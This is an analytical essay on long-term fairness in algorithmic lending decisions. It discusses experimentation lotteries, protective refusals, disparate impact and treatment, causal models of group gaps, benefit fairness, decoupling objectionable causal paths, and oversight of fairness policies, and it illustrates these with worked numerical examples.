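A bank that has never lent to people with low credit scores can learn how often they repay by approving some of them at random. Suppose it lends to 400 applicants it guesses have a 50% chance of repaying. The bank could then estimate their repayment rate to within about 5 percentage points. If its guess is right, about 200 borrowers will default and damage their credit scores. If the true rate is 75%, such loans raise scores on average, and thousands of later applicants could benefit.

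People who lose the lottery have little to complain about. The bank would have refused them anyway, and their group did not affect their chances. Winners who default have a stronger complaint, because the bank gave them a loan that it expected to lower their scores on average.

Fazelpour and colleagues compare such choices to clinical trials, which expose some people to harm so that doctors can treat later patients better. They argue that the value of a course of action includes what we learn from it, so we can't judge it by adding up the benefits and harms at each moment. But trial participants normally know they are in a trial and can decline, whereas a borrower may take approval as a sign that the bank expects them to repay. The bank should tell them if it doesn't. It could also promise not to report defaults to the credit bureau, but then some people might not bother to repay, and the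 experiment would no longer measure ordinary repayment.

It also matters who enters the lottery. The survey describes *meritocratic fairness*, which requires that an algorithm never favour a less qualified person over a more qualified one, even while it is still learning who is qualified. A lottery among everyone below the cutoff violates this, since somebody with a 0.3 chance of repaying may win while somebody with a 0.7 chance loses. The bank can avoid the problem by holding the lottery only among people it can't tell apart.

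The bank might want to experiment only on group 1, because it knows least about them. The survey reports a similar idea in hiring, where an algorithm gives extra weight to candidates who might turn out to be very good, to learn about groups the employer has rarely hired. But experimenting only on group 1 would be disparate treatment, and that group would suffer all the resulting defaults. The bank can avoid both problems by choosing applicants according to how uncertain it is about their scores, as long as those scores are not simply a stand-in for the group.

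### Refusing a loan for the borrower's sake

At high interest rates, a lender can profit from people whom its loans harm on average. Loans raise credit scores on average only when the chance of repayment is above two thirds. Among applicants with a 0.65 chance, about thirteen of every twenty would repay and seven would default. A lender that refuses all twenty for their own good protects the seven who would default, but also keeps the thirteen who would repay from raising their scores.

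An applicant can reasonably object that the risk is theirs to take. They may know things about their finances that the lender doesn't, and a car loan may get them to a job that matters more to them than their credit score. The case for refusal is much stronger when the chance of repayment is 0.3, since about fourteen of the twenty would default. Even so, a smaller loan or a lower interest rate might protect the borrower without taking away their choice.

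Refusing a loan because it would hurt the applicant differs from refusing one because it would widen a gap between groups. Turning down a member of group 0 who is very likely to repay would narrow the gap without helping anyone in group 1, which is levelling down. The applicant's claim to the loan seems decisive to me, and most people who care about equality could accept that.

When the same protective cutoff applies to everyone, the relevant legal idea is disparate impact. With a cutoff of two thirds, the bank in the made-up population would refuse 60 percent of group 1 and 20 percent of group 0. Under Title VII, the employment part of the 1964 Civil Rights Act, an employer would have to justify a neutral rule with such an effect. If the bank applied the protective cutoff only to group 1, that would be disparate treatment, and good intentions would be a weak defence. In 1991, the Supreme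 Court ruled that a battery maker could not bar fertile women from jobs involving lead, even though the company said it wanted to protect their future children.

### When ignoring group membership keeps a gap open

A bank may be unable to reach equality while treating applicants alike, even if it is willing to wait. *Long-Term Fair Decision Making through Deep Generative Models* explains why with a temporal causal graph, which has a copy of each variable for every time step. Group membership affects people's features at every step. Those features influence the decision, and the features and the decision both influence the features at the next step.

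Some paths from group membership to later features run through the bank's decisions, and others bypass them. The bank can change only the first kind. To make the groups equal, it has to choose decisions whose effects cancel those of everything else. Forbidding the bank from using group membership directly removes one of the arrows it could use for this.

A constructed example shows how far a bank can get. Let the gap be the number of points by which group 1's average credit score is below group 0's. Each year,

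next gap = 0.8 × gap + 12 − 30 × (approval rate in group 1 − approval rate in group 0)

The 12 points come from employers, schools and family wealth. A loan raises a borrower's score by 30 points on average. Suppose the bank sees only the score and group membership.

| Bank's rule | Group 1's approval rate compared with group 0's, in the long run | Gap in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores group; favours high scores | 40 points lower | 120 |
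| Approves both groups at the same rate | equal | 60 |
| Ignores group; favours low scores | 24 points higher | 24 |
| Uses group membership | 40 points higher | 0 |

No rule based on the score alone can keep the gap at zero. If the groups had the same scores, such a rule would approve them at the same rate, and the 12 points would open the gap again. To keep the groups equal, the bank would have to favour group 1 permanently, even over people outside it with the same scores, so it could not defend the unequal treatment as temporary.

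It would succeed if the 12 points disappeared. The gap would then shrink by a fifth each year under equal approval rates, and a temporary preference for group 1 could speed this up. The conflict in the example comes from disadvantage that continues outside the bank. *Long-Term Fair Decision Making* also proves that when the groups' features have nearly the same distribution, any group-blind rule whose decisions vary smoothly with those features comes close to demographic parity.

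The paper does not establish in general when the two aims conflict, and it leaves this for future research. Its method looks for a compromise by minimizing

λ₁ × long-term gap + λ₂ × prediction error + λ₃ × average direct effect of group membership on decisions

The three weights determine how much present unfairness the lender will accept for future equality. Someone who regards the applicant's claim as a constraint would reject any such trade-off and permit only rules that make the last term zero.

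### Fairness in who benefits

Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, find more room for agreement by using a different standard for present treatment. Their long-term goal is that both groups gain the same amount, on average, in qualifications such as credit scores. They split any difference between the groups' gains into three parts:

- The *direct* part comes from the immediate effect of approvals on people's qualifications.
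- The *indirect* part arises because decisions change people's conditions, which affects how much they gain later.
- The *spurious* part is the difference that would remain if the bank refused everyone.

Let the benefit Δ be how much more a person can expect to gain if the bank approves them than if it refuses them. *Benefit fairness* requires that people with equal benefits have the same chance of approval, whatever their group. If π is the probability of approval, the direct part equals

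average of π × Δ in group 0 − average of π × Δ in group 1

where the averages cover all the conditions people pass through over time. If benefits have the same distribution in both groups, benefit fairness makes the direct part zero. Fair treatment now and this part of equality later are then compatible.

Lear and Zhang say that when the distributions differ, benefit fairness is incompatible with removing the direct part. This is too strong. Suppose that in a single round, half of group 0 would gain 30 points from a loan and half would gain 10. In group 1, a fifth would gain 30 and the rest would gain 10. Both rules below satisfy benefit fairness:

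| Rule | Average gain, group 0 | Average gain, group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 20 | 14 |
| Approve everyone who would gain 10 and a third of those who would gain 30 | 10 | 10 |

The bank can meet both goals, but only by denying loans to many of the people who would benefit most from a loan. Both groups then gain less than if the bank had approved everyone. A lender in this position should give up on equalizing the direct part rather than on benefit fairness.

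Lear and Zhang tested their approach in a simulated lending market, where repayment raises a borrower's score by one step and default lowers it by one. A stronger penalty for violating benefit fairness reduced the direct part, while the indirect part changed less. Adding the penalty tended to lower the bank's earnings. Because equal gains leave any initial gap in place, Lear and Zhang give a second version of the goal that accounts for the groups' different starting points.

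Benefit fairness would rule out separate cutoffs for applicants who gain equally from a loan. It would allow separate cutoffs if members of group 1 gained more, perhaps because other lenders turn them away. But someone has to decide how to measure the gain. Lear and Zhang count a step near the top of the scale as larger than one near the bottom, because progress is harder near the top. Someone more concerned with poverty might count the step near the bottom as larger.

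### Separating objectionable from acceptable influences

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components*, try to remove injustice from a prediction without disturbing the acceptable parts of the process. They show that ordinary causal constraints can fail to do this.

For example, suppose yearly income in thousands of dollars is 20 + 2 × years of schooling − 6A. Group 1 is half the population and averages two fewer years of schooling, with a standard deviation of two years within each group. An analyst objects to the direct effect of A but accepts the effect of schooling. If the analyst forces A's coefficient to zero and refits the equation, the weight on schooling rises from 2 to 2.6, because schooling now partly stands in for group membership. The analyst accepted a weight of 2, but that doesn't justify a weight of 2.6.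 Tang, Wang and colleagues call such side effects *disguised procedural unfairness*.

Their method has four steps:

1. Label each arrow in the causal graph as objectionable or neutral. An objectionable arrow need not start at a protected attribute. It might run from a person's accent or height to their pay.
2. Fit the equation for each variable without any fairness constraint.
3. For a new person, calculate the variables in causal order. Along each objectionable arrow, replace the person's value with a fixed *reference point*. Leave the other inputs alone, except where an earlier replacement changes them.
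4. Choose the reference points that give the least advantaged people the best predictions on average.

In the income example, setting A = 0 along the objectionable arrow gives everyone the prediction 20 + 2 × years of schooling. The weight on schooling stays at 2.

The approach draws on two requirements from John Rawls. The first, that people with the same ability and willingness to use it should have the same prospects, is the reason for leaving neutral arrows alone. The second, the difference principle, guides the choice of reference points. On a standard dataset of US incomes, the method raised women's approval rates above those of an unconstrained model, while Chiappa's path-specific method lowered the already very low rate among low-income women. In one version, the best reference points treated everybody as married along the arrow from marital status to income, and as female along the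 arrow from sex to income.

Every approval counts as a benefit in these results, which is wrong for a loan that is likely to end in default. The method also covers only static settings. A bank could extend it by choosing reference points based on applicants' later finances instead of their approval rates, but would then need a transition rule.

Engineers can carry out the last three steps, but labeling the arrows is a moral judgement with legal consequences. *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023) argues that machine learning engineers are responsible for justice in predictions, which it distinguishes from justice in the decisions people make using those predictions. It also warns engineers against trying to build a just society by technocratic means. On that view, engineers should explain how each arrow affects the prediction. Legislators, courts or regulators should settle disputes about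 which arrows are objectionable when the public has a stake.

### Detect, regulate, compensate, repeat

The survey by Tang and colleagues divides the work differently, into a sequence that ends with new data and starts again. It leaves compensation to policy and other outside parties. The table applies the sequence to the town with biased employers and adds who would be best placed to do each part:

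| Stage | Work in the town | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect discrimination in the data | Estimate how group membership affects employment and repayment | A regulator or independent researchers with records from many firms |
| Regulate predictions | Check that the bank's model does not add new unfairness | The bank and its engineers, with outside audits |
| Compensate for what remains | Enforce employment law, pay for training, improve schools | Government |
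| Repeat | Collect new records and see whether the effects have shrunk | The regulator or researchers |

One reason for this sequence is that a bank is the wrong institution to fix schools. Tang and colleagues give the example of a group that must make more effort than others to turn a refusal into an acceptance, both for loans and for school admission. The same pattern in unrelated decisions suggests a broad disadvantage, and one investment in the group's education could help with both. Separate corrections by each bank and school would be less effective.

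However, this town's data fail the first stage, and the bank still has to decide about this year's applicants while the government works on the causes. The survey acknowledges that detecting discrimination does not easily lead to a way of correcting it. It also gives no rule for what the bank may do if the government never acts. In that case, the argument for unequal treatment by the bank is stronger in one respect, because nobody else is helping, but the refused applicant is no more responsible for the gap than before.

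The regulator should also not treat a satisfactory audit of predictions as evidence that people are better off. In *What if algorithmic fairness is a category error?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that it is usually unclear how the statistical properties of algorithms relate to what happens to people. The last stage should therefore track employment, debt and income as well as approval rates.

### Judging the whole path

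Fazelpour and colleagues argue that we should morally judge the whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of decisions and social conditions over time. Two policies can reach the same gap in ten years and still differ morally if one wrongs many more people along the way. They say we should not simply assume that injustices on the path to a better state are "permissible transient costs".

How quickly a policy narrows a gap also matters. Suppose one policy cuts a 20-point gap to 6 within two years and leaves it there, while another takes fifteen years to close it completely. The first is better for people who apply soon, and the second for people who apply later. Fazelpour and colleagues offer no general formula for comparing them, because the comparison depends on what generations owe one another.

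They also prefer *robust* policies, which work under a wide range of conditions, to policies that are ideal only if everything goes to plan. They cite a simulated job market in which only some employers followed a version of demographic parity. The benefit to the disadvantaged group dropped quickly as more employers ignored the rule, so if half the employers complied, the group would get less than half the benefit. Other versions held up better but segregated the workforce, because disadvantaged candidates went to the employers that complied and advantaged candidates went to the rest.

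Planning for other people's bad behaviour can make a decision maker complicit in it. In one of Fazelpour and colleagues' examples, an algorithm compares two candidates for a job serving customers in a very racist society. The better-qualified candidate belongs to a minority, so customers will make it harder for them to succeed. Ignoring the customers' racism could expose this candidate to poor reviews and a short career, but ranking the other candidate higher would give in to it. Working with the data generating process always carries this danger, because the decision maker takes part of an unjust process as given. The employer could hire the minority candidate and change how it handles customer complaints, but the algorithm can't recommend this if its designers built it only to rank candidates.

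Designers' choices about what to include in a model are open to moral criticism. A model that tracks credit scores but not evictions will lead to different policies from one that tracks both. Fazelpour and colleagues recommend involving people with different perspectives and aims, who may notice effects that the designers missed.

To use the lower cutoff under this approach, the bank would have to forecast the gap in ten years and also publish, before starting, how many people it expects to refuse because of their group, what it will measure each year, and what result would end the policy. An outside body should have the power to stop the policy, as an independent committee can halt a clinical trial, because a bank whose profits or reputation depend on the policy may be slow to admit that it is failing. These safeguards would not make separate cutoffs lawful, and someone who thinks the refused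 applicant's claim is absolute would still reject them. Others would at least have the assurance that applicants are refused because of their group only under a policy that is narrowing the gap.
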